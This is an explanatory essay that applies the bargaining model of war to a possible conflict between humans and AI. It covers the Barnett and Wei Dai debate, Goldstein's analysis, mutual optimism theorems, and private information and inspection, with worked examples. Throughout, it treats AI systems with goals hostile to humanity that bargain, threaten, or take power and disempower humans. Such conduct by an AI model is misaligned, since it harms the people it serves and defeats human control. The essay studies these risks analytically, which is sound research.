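# Rationality, bargaining and the risk of war between humans and AI

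## The argument and the bargaining model behind it

In the bargaining model of war, a theory from political science, war is a costly gamble over a disputed prize, and two parties fight when they fail to agree on a division of the prize that both would prefer to fighting. Writers on AI safety, a field that aims to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, have applied the model to a possible conflict between humans and AI systems. "AI" here means systems that can plan, have goals that conflict with human goals, and can fight or bargain at roughly the scale of a state.

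Researchers disagree about how rationality affects the risk of war between humans and AI. Humans misjudge wars before starting them, and sometimes fight when they would clearly gain more from a deal. A capable AI might make fewer such mistakes. In 2024 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on the economics of AI, argued that humans already live mostly at peace despite their irrationality, and that there is no obvious reason to expect more war when one side reasons better.

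### The exchange between Barnett and Wei Dai

Barnett made the argument in April 2024, in the comments on the forum post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Leong, 2024). The post linked to a paper of the same title by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Part of his case is that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI whose goals differ from ours will try to take power from us.

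Barnett replied that this proves too much. Large countries have goals that differ from those of other countries, and they do not constantly try to conquer the world. He wrote that the common view in social science is that the cost of war holds them back more than any moral constraint does. Dung disagreed, arguing that the closer comparison is a single, well-coordinated human agent with enough power and no concern at all for other people, who probably would try to take control.

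Barnett then turned to economic models of war, which already describe people as completely misaligned with strangers, with no overlap in their goals. War is still rarely the normal outcome in these models. Most people he has asked expect ordinary humans to trade and compromise with genetically engineered humans, even much smarter ones, and with human minds emulated on computers, yet many of them expect war with AI. They usually tell him that engineered or emulated humans would share our values. Barnett answers that shared values play no part in the models, where peace results from what both sides would lose by fighting and gain by trading.

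Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote an early proposal for digital currency, replied the next day that economists are still confused about war. Rational agents settle in the simplest model but fight in many variations of it, and nobody has established which variation explains real wars. Wei Dai added that war among agents who care only about outcomes might even be "the default in some sense". Human error is one way war can come about. If the two sides hold incompatible estimates of who would win, each will demand more than the other will grant.

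Barnett accepted that route as possible. His reply, posted less than half an hour later, contains the argument at issue, which comes to this:

1. Humans are irrational already.
2. Wars between humans are frequent but are not the default. At any given time the vast majority of people are not in a war zone or fighting.
3. The main difference between a conflict among humans and a conflict between humans and AIs is, by assumption, that one side is more rational.
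4. So there is no clear reason to expect the move from two irrational parties to one irrational and one rational party to make war more likely.

Barnett concludes that war between humans and AIs is not the default outcome. He grants that human irrationality could cause one, and he calls such a war plausible ("say >10% chance"). He also doubts that the sides would divide cleanly into humans and AIs.

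The list contains a comparative claim, that war is no more likely between humans and an AI than between human groups, and an absolute claim, that war is not what usually happens. Suppose the chance of war in some dispute between human groups is 5%, and that it rises to 15% when an AI replaces one of the groups. The comparative claim would then be badly wrong, but the absolute claim would still hold. The word "default" is also imprecise. Someone who puts the chance of war at 30% could agree with Barnett, since war is then the less likely outcome, and still share most of Wei Dai's worry.

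The list also has a gap between its third and fourth lines. The step from one side being more rational to war being no more likely assumes that added rationality on one side does not itself raise the risk. Barnett does not argue for this premise. He writes that he is not sure why anyone would expect the change to make things more warlike, which leaves the burden of proof on those who do. That is fair in a comment thread, and the premise may well be right as a starting presumption, but someone could overturn it by naming a mechanism through which one-sided rationality makes agreement harder.

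Barnett took the third line from the example under discussion, in which human error caused the war. Wei Dai replied that people have long experience of fighting each other but none of fighting AIs, so they are likely to judge their chances much less accurately against AIs. Wei Dai thought it a more serious problem that neither side might be able to credibly assure the other that it would keep the peace. The two also disagreed about how much empathy contributes to peace among humans. They did not settle any of this in the thread.

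The subject soon reached academic philosophy. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to humans and AIs at length and concludes that war between them is relatively likely. In the forum post introducing the paper, he credits a comment thread between Barnett and Wei Dai as part of his inspiration.

### How the bargaining model works

Barnett's appeal to economic models of war rests mainly on James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asks why wars happen even though everyone knows beforehand that they are costly. He sorts the usual explanations into three groups. Some scholars blame irrational leaders, who neglect the costs or misread the situation. Some point to leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Others hold that even rational leaders who weigh the costs may end up fighting. Fearon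 examines only this last group of explanations, and asks what could stop such leaders from reaching a deal that spares both of them the costs.

The framework has since become standard. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe this as a shift away from explaining wars by what the winner wanted. A motive for gain explains why two states are in dispute, but not why they settled the dispute by fighting, because the likely loser could have conceded at the outset and spared both sides the losses of war. Lake and Wan also say that the framework's major challenge is doubt about whether decision-makers are rational. Barnett's argument therefore applies a theory that Fearon built for rational parties in the area where its users are least sure of it.

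The model itself needs very little. Two parties, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. It could be territory, money, or control over some resource. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and takes everything, and B wins with probability 1 − *p* and takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount *c*<sub>A</sub> and costs B an amount *c*<sub>B</sub>, in the same units as the prize. War is therefore worth this much to each of them on average:

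- to A: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − *c*<sub>A</sub> = *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>
- to B: 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>

Suppose a peaceful division gives A a share *x* and B the rest, 1 − *x*. A prefers the deal to war if *x* is greater than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, which is the same as *x* being less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both therefore prefer the deal to war whenever *x* is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, which is called the bargaining range.

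Fearon represents the possible settlements as a line from 0 to 1, with B's favourite outcome at 0, where A gets nothing, and A's favourite at 1. The bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's probability of winning a war and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are each side's cost of fighting. Its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, the total cost of the war, so the parties are in effect bargaining over how to share what they save by not fighting.

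If A and B are evenly matched (*p* = 0.5) and fighting reduces each one's payoff by 0.1, war is worth 0.4 to each. The bargaining range for A's share then runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and both parties prefer any division inside it to war. Even a lopsided split of 0.42 to A and 0.58 to B leaves A slightly better off than a war would. In Fearon's own example, two sides are dividing $100, and going to war costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning it all. War is then worth $30 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

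The costs in this model are relative to the value of the prize. Fearon notes that *c*<sub>A</sub> is large when A has little to gain from winning, even if A expects little damage. So *c*<sub>A</sub> is small when the prize is enormous compared with the damage. In a dispute over who controls most of the world's future resources, a war that would be ruinous by ordinary standards might count as a cost of only 0.02. The bargaining range would still exist, but it would be so narrow that a small misjudgment would be enough to miss it.

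The result depends on three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, and rational parties know there is one, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, the parties are risk-averse or risk-neutral, so they like half of the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Third, the prize is divisible. Fearon thinks this condition is easier to meet than it looks, because states can trade one issue against another or simply pay, as the United States did for Louisiana. If all three assumptions hold, there is a range of deals that both parties prefer to war, but they may still fail to find one or to keep it.

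Relative power moves the range without changing its width. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example above, the range moves from 0.4–0.6 to 0.8–1.0. A now gets at least 0.8 and B at most 0.2, but there is as much room for agreement as before. Lake and Wan make the general point that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war. Barnett relies on this when he writes that the models are robust to differences in power and to misalignment, the two reasons people most often give for thinking that AI is an exception.

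He is right about the model, but the same feature means that peace guarantees the weaker party little. When Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, again used Fearon to argue that conflicting preferences need not lead to conflict, Steven Byrnes replied that the negotiated solution may be what we normally call extortion. As AIs grow stronger and humans have less to offer, he argued, the deal that both sides prefer to war gets worse for humans, until they are offered only a painless death in return for not resisting. Even that offer lies inside the bargaining range. A low risk of war is therefore compatible with the disempowerment that Dung predicts, so arguing that war is unlikely is not enough to rebut Dung's argument.

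The bargaining model is also less useful when one party is far stronger than the other. Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the disparity grows. Humans, for example, do not bargain with ants before stepping on an ant-hill. One reader of his post objected that AI doom might resemble a hurricane or an asteroid more than a rival, and that neither can be negotiated with. Another doubted that humans and AIs would each form a single unified party. Goldstein answered that his analysis needs only some AI, or some group of AIs acting together, with enough power to compete strategically with human states. The objections do show that Barnett's argument applies to parties that can make and receive offers, and neither of which can defeat the other without losses.

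### What "rational" and "irrational" mean

A rational party here is one that maximises expected utility, using beliefs that fit its evidence. It estimates how likely each action is to lead to each outcome given what it knows, weighs the outcomes by how much it wants them, and picks the action with the best average. The party can want anything, so it need not be kind or peaceful, or share anyone else's values.

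Fearon uses a stricter standard, taken from the economist John Harsanyi, under which two truly rational agents with the same information must reach the same estimate of any uncertain event. If two general staffs study the same facts about weapons and terrain but reach different conclusions because the problem is hard, Fearon calls this bounded rationality, meaning reasoning within the limits of a finite mind, and leaves it out of his theory. No human government would meet this standard, and it would be surprising if any real AI system met it in full. Barnett's phrase "more rational" describes a matter of degree, and sorting parties into "rational" and "irrational" simplifies it.

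Different forms of irrationality enter the model at different places, as the example with *p* = 0.5 and costs of 0.1 will show.

A party with **wrong beliefs** pursues its aims sensibly but has poor grounds for its picture of the world. Fearon mentions leaders who come to believe their own nationalist rhetoric about the courage of their soldiers. If A is convinced that its chance of winning is 0.8, it will insist on a share of at least 0.7, although B has no reason to grant more than 0.6.

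**Fixed strategies.** The party follows a rule regardless of the circumstances or consequences. Suppose A always demands 0.7, even though it knows that each side is equally likely to win a war. B would get 0.3 from the deal and 0.4 from a war, so B fights. A gets 0.4 on average, when it could have had nearly 0.6 by demanding less.

**Passions that override aims.** The party knows the odds and could choose its demands freely, but anger or humiliation takes over when it decides. For example, B rejects an offer of 0.45 because it is insulting, fights, and gets 0.4. On reflection, B would have preferred to accept.

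Real leaders mix these, and the lines between them are not always clear. Anger, for example, can distort beliefs as well as override aims. The distinction is still useful because a rational opponent can respond to each differently. It might correct a wrong belief by showing evidence. If a party will make the same demand whatever the evidence, the opponent may still be able to work around the demand once it knows the rule that party follows.

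A taste for fighting does not belong on any of these lists. Fearon claims that war is always wasteful, but explicitly exempts states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, as a "consumption good". If A gets 0.25 worth of satisfaction from the fight itself, its net cost of war is 0.1 − 0.25, or −0.15, and it will accept no share below 0.65. B still grants at most 0.6. There is no bargaining range, so the parties go to war, though A has made no mistake in acting on its unusual preference. In general, the range disappears whenever one side's enjoyment of war exceeds the two sides' combined costs. Something similar holds for a party that loves risk. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception.

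Others make the same distinction between bad reasoning and hostile preferences. *The puzzle of war*, an explainer on Fearon's model for a general audience, lists irrationality and "unreasonable" preferences as separate causes of war. In his later post, Barnett says that his argument does not apply to any AI that wants to steal or break property norms as an end in itself. He expects such agents to be a small subset of possible agents.

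For the argument about irrationality, replacing an irrational party with a rational one must change only how well the party reasons. Everything else, including its aims, strength and costs of fighting, must stay the same. If an AI reasons better than the human government it replaces but also cares less about the destruction a war would cause, any rise in the risk of war may come from the second difference.

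### The three pairings

With two kinds of party there are three possible pairs.

| Pair | Example | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Both irrational | Two human states | The history of human war and peace |
| Mixed: one rational, one irrational | Humans and a more rational AI | No record of human–AI wars |
| Both rational | The idealised states of Fearon's theory | The bargaining model and its known failures |

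Barnett's comments draw on the top and bottom rows, but his conclusion is about the middle row. On 16 April he wrote that war is usually costlier and more wasteful than trade between rational parties who are well informed and able to negotiate. On 17 April he pointed to the relative peace among irrational humans. Goldstein's analysis does not cover the middle row either, at least officially, because he assumes that both sides will by and large act rationally. He calls this a "worst-case scenario", meaning that war may break out even when both play their best strategy.

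The middle row can't be inferred from the other two. If two irrational parties fight in 5% of their disputes and two rational parties in 1%, the figure for a mixed pair need not fall between them, because the risk of war depends on how the parties fit together as well as on how good each of them is. Two parties may have habits or errors that match, and improving only one party can create a mismatch. So even a perfect record of peace between rational parties would not prove Barnett's claim, nor would a poor record refute it.

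*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) models escalation between two sides that each choose how much danger to accept before conceding, and it varies how much each side knows about the value of prevailing. If the two start out equally informed, improving one side's information at first makes peace more likely, as Barnett's argument requires. But this does not hold from every unequal starting point. In one example, one side is fully informed throughout and the other starts out poorly informed. As the second side learns more, peace first becomes less likely and then more likely. Being well informed is not the same as being rational, and a well-informed party can still be stubborn or angry. Still, if improving one side's information can make peace either more or less likely in so simple a model, Barnett's missing premise cannot be taken for granted in a more complex setting.

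## Why two rational parties might keep the peace, and how they can still fight

The case for peace is easiest to make when both parties are rational. They look at the same evidence about weapons, resources and allies and reach the same estimate of how a war would end. They then divide the prize in line with that estimate and avoid the losses of a war. That split lies inside the bargaining range, however much they dislike each other.

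Participants on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, debated this reasoning in June 2017. One argued that sufficiently rational agents will never go to war. War wastes resources, so on this view it happens only when two agents expect different outcomes, which means at least one of them has a false belief that harms it. Superintelligent machines would agree on the likely result and trade accordingly. Another participant cited Fearon's paper in reply, which gives two main reasons why rational states fight: each has private information, and neither can be sure that the other will keep a deal. This participant accepted that superintelligent machines might be able to bind themselves to agreements, but thought the problem of private information was harder to dismiss. An agent can get a larger share by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight, so it has good reason to keep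 its secrets when war is a real possibility.

The optimist suggested several ways around this. An AI with a secret advantage could ask for a larger share, and its rival could agree to a checking procedure and commit in advance to concede more if the check confirmed the advantage. Two AIs could fight over 1% of the universe, or simulate a war, and treat the result as binding for everything else. They could also design a joint successor that pursued both sets of goals, build it where both could watch, gradually hand over their resources to it and shut themselves down. The sceptics pointed out that admitting to a secret advantage gives some of it away, and that the advantage might itself be a way of cheating on such agreements. The participant who had cited Fearon suspected that agents who know too little about each other to strike a bargain might also know too little to agree on the checks.

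Part of the disagreement was about the word "rational". The optimist meant something close to a mathematical ideal, well above any human, and included the ability to make binding commitments. Agents who predictably missed a gain open to both of them did not count as rational. This makes it nearly true by definition that rational agents keep the peace. But a party can maximise expected utility on good evidence, have no way to bind itself or prove what it knows, and end up in a war it would have been better off avoiding. The optimist also conceded that an irrational agent can cause all sorts of waste, so the claim that rational agents keep the peace never covered a human government facing an AI.

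### What common knowledge of rationality adds

Two parties can reason well and still disagree about who would win a war, because they may have different evidence. A knows how well its own troops are trained, and B knows about its own new weapon, so both might have good reason to be confident. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) uses a dice game to show why two rational parties would still find it hard to stay confident.

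Alice and Bob each roll a die, look only at their own, and decide whether to play. If both agree, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and both pay a small fee. If either declines, neither gains or loses anything. If Bob would play on any roll, Alice should play on a 4, 5 or 6, because his die is then more likely to be lower than hers than higher. The same is true for Bob. But if Bob plays only on a 4 or more, Alice cannot win with a 4, so she stops playing on it, and Bob reasons the same way. Now each plays only on a 5 or a 6, so a 5 cannot win either. If each plays only on a 6, they always tie and both lose the fee. Rational players therefore never play, whatever they roll.

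In the same way, if B is ready to fight, A should suspect that B knows something that is bad news for A. This reasoning can be carried to its conclusion only if rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both parties are rational, both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. If Alice thinks Bob might play whatever he rolls, a 5 is a good roll again.

Patty and Weber (2001), in *Agreeing to Fight*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2006, apply the idea to states. They build on a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann, which says that two rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly go on disagreeing just because they have seen different evidence. In their model two countries each choose to fight or to defer, and war happens only if both choose to fight. They conclude that war never occurs in equilibrium if four conditions hold:

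- War is inefficient: both countries know beforehand that it will leave them with less in total than peace.
- Both countries are rational, which here includes updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of new evidence.
- Their rationality is common knowledge.
- War requires the consent of both.

Either country can secure peace by deferring, so a war can happen only if both expect to do at least as well by fighting. But war leaves less to share, so those expectations cannot both be right, and countries that know each other to be rational cannot both hold them. The proof also needs a fifth condition, that the two countries assigned the same probabilities to everything before receiving their separate evidence. Fey and Ramsay state this condition explicitly and prove a more general theorem, in which the terms of the peaceful settlement can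 also depend on what each side privately knows.

They also show that peace in their games does not require perfectly rational parties. War still does not occur if leaders ignore bad news, or take information at face value and miss what they could infer from silence. If a dispute between humans and an AI worked like these games, replacing a fallible human party with a better reasoner would not affect the risk of war, because there would already be no risk.

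The weak point is the consent condition. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar object that Fey and Ramsay let one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. They illustrate this with a model in which a satisfied state can always reopen talks after the other side rejects an offer, and a dissatisfied state cannot attack while talks continue. The satisfied state never concedes anything, and the dissatisfied one gets less than it would expect from a war. There is peace only because the rules forbid the dissatisfied state to attack. The objection also applies to Patty and Weber's model, where a country can prevent a war by choosing not to fight. A country facing invasion can usually surrender, but it cannot keep the existing terms just by declining to fight. Fey and Ramsay (2016) modelled the bargaining itself in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining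 Model of War*. They found that war can occur, and that optimism on both sides is at best a partial explanation for it.

Patty and Weber use the theorem to try to explain why democracies rarely fight each other, although many studies find that they are no less likely than other states to fight non-democracies. Democratic decisions involve more people, and groups tend to reason better than individuals. They cite a survey of 139 studies in which groups usually outperformed the average individual, though not the best one. Democracies should therefore come closer to the rationality that the theorem requires. Patty and Weber still expect a democracy to go to war if it is fairly sure of winning and believes its opponent is betting irrationally. They also mention wars between democracies in which most citizens of one did not regard the other as democratic, and interpret these as failures of common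 knowledge.

*It takes two* (2004) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the parties have private information. Two democracies are the most likely to settle a dispute peacefully, but a democracy and a non-democracy are not necessarily more likely to do so than two non-democracies. This is weak evidence about AI, because democracy is only a loose proxy for rationality and the pattern has other explanations, such as norms of compromise or leaders who answer to voters. Still, it suggests that having one rational party might bring none of the benefit of having two. That is compatible with Barnett's claim, which is only that a rational party and an irrational one are no more likely to fight than two irrational parties.

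### Why expected-utility maximisers still fight

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a series written with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, extends Fearon's list to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. Clifton assumes only that each party maximises its expected utility, and calls a conflict costly if all the parties would have preferred a particular other outcome. Apart from a few implausible cases, Clifton attributes costly conflict between such parties to private information, inability to commit or miscoordination. The parties may also fight because conflict is not costly to one of them.

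**Private information** can lead to fighting when one party does not know how strong the other is, or how willing to fight, and the other has reasons not to reveal it. The uninformed party may then do best by risking war.

An **inability to commit** can lead to war when both parties would prefer a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. In Clifton's example, two countries want a holy site that they cannot divide. They could avoid war by holding a lottery for it, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something bound it to do so. The same problem arises when one party expects the other to grow much stronger.

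**Miscoordination.** Parties may fail to reach a peaceful outcome even when one is available and stable. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each would most like the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. If each thinks the other is likely enough to swerve, both drive straight and crash. Parties run the same risk when they commit to demands before they know what the other has committed to.

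Finally, **conflict may not leave one side worse off**. A spiteful party wants to harm the other, and an unforgiving one would rather punish it forever than accept less than its preferred settlement. Clifton thinks the pure cases are unlikely, but milder versions make the other causes of conflict worse by shrinking the bargaining range. Training could produce such preferences. For instance, if developers select AI systems for beating opponents, a system may do better by accepting a loss to inflict a larger one on its opponent.

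A 2010 theorem by Ehud Kalai and colleagues is the starting point for arguing that the list omits nothing important. If the parties have complete information, can make commitments conditional on each other's, and can agree to settle a matter by a shared random draw, then they can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. So if a game has only wasteful equilibria, at least one of these conditions must fail. The list also includes miscoordination because the theorem establishes only that a peaceful equilibrium exists, and rational parties may still not find it.

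### Private information and the rational gamble

Suppose A and B are evenly matched and war would cost A 0.1. War would cost B 0.05 if B is tough and 0.3 if B is weak. B knows which type it is, but A does not. War is therefore worth 0.45 to a tough B and 0.20 to a weak one, and B accepts any offer at least that good. A makes a single offer, and they fight if B refuses it.

| A offers B | A's payoff if B is weak | A's payoff if B is tough |
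|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40, through war |

The offer of 0.45 is safe, because either kind of B accepts it. The offer of 0.20 is a gamble. If *t* is the probability that B is tough, the gamble is worth this much to A on average:

0.80 × (1 − *t*) + 0.40 × *t* = 0.80 − 0.40*t*

This is more than 0.55 whenever *t* is below 0.625. If *t* is 0.3, the low offer is worth 0.68 on average, so a rational A makes it and accepts a 30% risk of war. If war comes, neither side has made a mistake, even though the war destroys 0.15 between them and both would have preferred a deal that gave B 0.5.

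A tough B would like to warn A, but a weak B would give the same warning, because it gets 0.45 instead of 0.20 if A believes it. A therefore learns nothing from talk. This is why Fearon argues that lack of information cannot by itself explain war between rational states, because they could in principle ask each other. The explanation must also include whatever stops them from answering honestly.

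Now suppose that A is timid and always offers 0.45, whatever the odds. When *t* is 0.3, A loses 0.13 on average, so the strategy is poor by A's own standards, but A never fights. If a rational party with the same strength, costs and aims replaces A, the risk of war rises from zero to 30%. A mechanism like this could overturn Barnett's missing premise, and it shows that a rational party may not be peaceful. The comparison works only if A's timidity is a flaw in its strategy. A party that strongly disliked risk might make the same safe offer for good reasons, and replacing it with a bolder party would change the preferences as well as the reasoning.

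Rationality can also reduce the risk. A reckless A that always offers 0.20 fights every tough opponent. If *t* is 0.7, its risk of war is 70%, while a rational A would make the safe offer and have no risk. If *t* is below 0.625, the reckless and rational parties make the same offer, so replacing one with the other changes nothing. The effect of replacing a human party with a rational one therefore depends on whether the human party was too cautious or too aggressive, and on how likely the opponent is to be tough.

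Slantchev and Tarar work through the same trade-off with uncertainty about B's strength instead of its costs. Let *p*<sub>s</sub> be the chance that a strong B would win a war and *p*<sub>w</sub> the chance that a weak B would. In their model A gambles when the probability that B is strong is below this threshold:

(*p*<sub>s</sub> − *p*<sub>w</sub>) / (*p*<sub>s</sub> − *p*<sub>w</sub> + *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>)

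The top line is the extra share that A would have to give a strong B. The costs of war appear only in the bottom line, so lower costs make A more willing to gamble on the low offer. If B's chance of winning is either 0.75 or 0.25 and war costs each side 0.1 of the prize, the threshold is about 0.71. If the prize is so valuable that war costs each side only 0.01 of it, the threshold rises to about 0.96. A would then make the low offer even if it were 95% sure that B was strong, so two rational parties might be very likely to fight over an enormous prize.

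In these models, B's refusal is informative only because it carries a real risk of war. If A could always make a second offer, a weak B would also refuse 0.20 and wait for better terms, so A couldn't tell it from a tough B. One objection is that denying A a second offer seems artificial, because A regrets its gamble before the war has started. Once B refuses 0.20, A knows that B is tough, and A would rather offer 0.45 than fight.

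A does not always regret the gamble, even after B refuses. Suppose there are three types of B, with a 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 chance of winning, and war costs each side 0.1. A thinks the probabilities of these types are about 37%, 33% and 30%. A does best to start by offering 0.15, which only the weakest type accepts. If B refuses, A raises its estimate that B is the strongest type to 47%. The safe offer of 0.65, which all three types would accept, is worth making only if that estimate is above 56%. So if A gets a second chance, it offers 0.40 and risks war again.

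### Proof, inspection and copies

A no longer has to gamble if B can prove what it knows. In the example with uncertain costs, a tough B would show that war costs it only 0.05, and A would offer 0.45 or slightly more. If B offered no proof, A would conclude that it was weak and offer 0.20. Neither case would lead to war. With *t* at 0.3, A's average payoff would rise from 0.68 to 0.725. This gain equals the expected cost of the wars avoided.

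Economists call the general version of this argument unraveling. If there are many types, the toughest has a reason to prove itself, then the next toughest has a reason to distinguish itself from those still silent, and so on until only the weakest stays silent. So the possibility of proof can be enough to reveal every party's type. This can leave weak parties worse off. If *t* is 0.7, a weak B that nobody can inspect gets the safe offer of 0.45, but it would get only 0.20 if tough parties could prove themselves, so it might try to keep proof impossible.

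Proof of strength can also endanger the party that gives it. Suppose B's strength depends on a secret technology, and A could find a countermeasure after seeing how it works. Clifton suggests that B could reveal the secret on condition that A commits not to exploit it. They could then settle the dispute by a lottery in which B's chance of winning equals its chance of winning a war. AIs might also be able to copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have the copies report back only what the parties need to reach a bargain. According to a 2022 result by DiGiovanni and Clifton, parties that can conditionally disclose information and make commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available.

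Work on program equilibrium studies an extreme form of inspection, in which every player is a computer program that can read the others' source code. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. One solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players use it, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching to a different program. But two such programs that differ in a trivial detail would defect against each other. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld discusses programs that simulate each other instead, and how robust their equilibria are.

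Real AI systems are much harder to read than these short programs. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists better interpretability tools (methods for working out what happens inside an AI system) among the capabilities AIs might develop to make their commitments verifiable. Clifton gives several reasons why even two AIs might fail to use such methods. Building a more transparent successor may take so long that a rival pulls ahead. AIs may become able to start a destructive war before they can inspect each other. A very complex system's willingness to fight may also be impossible to summarise, so that others could learn it only by running resource-intensive simulations. Partial progress could even make things worse, since parties that can commit more credibly can also threaten more credibly, and may make threats more often.

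Mutual inspection would be harder still between humans and an AI. A government can open its bases to inspectors, which may prove how many missiles it has, but it cannot copy itself and let the copy be examined. Its willingness to bear losses depends on what its leaders and citizens would do under pressure, which they may not know themselves. States have traditionally shown resolve through costly signals such as mobilising troops, by which, as Slantchev and Tarar describe it, they deliberately risk war in order to be believed.

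People who hold a copy of an AI can run it and study it in ways that no state can study a rival's cabinet. But Goldstein notes that AI systems learn their strategies in training rather than from programmers, which leaves people with little insight into how a system will pursue its goals. A system may also behave differently in unfamiliar conditions than it did in tests. An AI could explain itself, but people unable to check the explanation would have to trust it, or trust another AI to check it for them. Even source code is weak evidence unless the recipient can confirm that the AI is actually running it, a worry that also came up in the LessWrong debate.

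Proof matters less if the AI can already tell whether the humans are tough or weak. Suppose A is an AI that can judge this about a human B from speeches, budgets and past crises. It offers 0.45 to a tough B and 0.20 to a weak one, so there is no war, but the humans never get more than the minimum they would accept. If the humans make the offer instead and cannot tell whether the AI is tough or weak, they still have to choose between a safe offer and a gamble.

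## Disagreement about who would win

A party that gambles on a low offer can miss a deal that both sides prefer to war. Two parties can also disagree so much about their chances of winning that no such deal exists. Wei Dai had this second kind of war in mind in the exchange with Barnett. Better reasoning seems most likely to prevent this kind, because at least one of the incompatible estimates must be wrong.

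### When no deal exists

Let *a* be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and *b* be B's estimate of its own chance. If the two agree about the odds, *a* and *b* add up to 1. A accepts any share above *a* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B accepts any share above *b* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. The whole prize is worth 1, so no division satisfies both if their minimum shares add up to more than 1. This happens when

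*a* + *b* > 1 + *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>

If war costs each side 0.1, the limit is 1.2. The parties can then disagree by up to 0.2 and still find terms that both prefer to fighting.

In Wei Dai's example, an AI faction gives itself a 99% chance of winning and the humans give themselves 50%. If fighting would do each side harm worth 0.1 of the prize, the AI insists on at least 0.89 of it and the humans on at least 0.40, which together exceed the whole. Because the two probabilities sum to 1.49, a deal would exist only if the combined harm were at least 0.49 of the prize.

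Goldstein instead treats the cost of war as the fraction *d* of the prize that fighting destroys, whoever wins. The limit is then 1/(1 − *d*), or 1.25 if war destroys a fifth of the prize. In both versions, the limit approaches 1 as the cost of war shrinks relative to the stakes. If each side's cost is only 0.02, the limit is 1.04, so estimates of 0.53 and 0.52, which add up to 1.05, rule out a deal.

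If Wei Dai's AI is right that it has a 99% chance of winning, the humans could prevent the war by lowering their estimate of their own chances from 0.50 to 0.21. There would also be no war if both sides made the humans' mistake. If a human government stood in the AI's place and also thought the odds were even, the two sides' estimates would sum to 1.0, and the stronger government would settle for about half of a prize that it could almost certainly have taken.

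### Correcting one of two mistaken parties

Suppose that A and B are human states, that each would in fact win half the time, and that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Then suppose that a rational party that knows the true odds replaces one of them. A rational party could have poor evidence and so not know the odds, but assuming that it does know them makes the effect easy to see.

| Beliefs | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Sum | Does a deal exist? |
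|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state overrates itself | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.30 | No |
| The same, with a rational A | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.15 | Yes |
| Both states overrate A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Yes |
| The same, with a rational B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 | No |
| The same, with a rational A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | Yes |

Barnett's argument works well when each state overrates itself. If one side's estimate becomes accurate, the sum of the two estimates falls below the limit, and a deal is possible even though the other side is still mistaken. The terms favour the mistaken side. Here that is B, which demands at least 0.55. A does better to accept that demand than to fight, because it expects only 0.40 from a war.

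The result is different when both states wrongly believe that A is much stronger. Because they agree, B concedes between 0.7 and 0.9 of the prize and there is no war. If B is rational instead, it knows that it would win half the time. It expects 0.40 from fighting, and A offers it at most 0.30. B understands why A demands so much, but war is still better for B than anything A will offer. Replacing an irrational B with a rational one therefore causes a war here, even though the rational B makes no mistake.

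The outcome also depends on which party is replaced. If a rational party takes A's place instead, it knows that it is weaker than B thinks, and B still gives way. A rational AI is therefore in most danger of war with humans who overrate themselves. Humans who overrate the AI may concede more than they need to, but the two sides will reach a deal.

### Shared and independent errors

A simple model, which does not come from the literature, generalises these cases. Let *p* be A's true chance of winning. A's estimate of that chance is *p* + *e*<sub>A</sub>, and B's estimate of the same chance is *p* + *e*<sub>B</sub>, where *e*<sub>A</sub> and *e*<sub>B</sub> are their errors. B therefore puts its own chance at 1 − *p* − *e*<sub>B</sub>. The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to

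1 + *e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub>

and no deal exists if *e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub> is greater than the total cost of war. Errors that both sides share cancel out.

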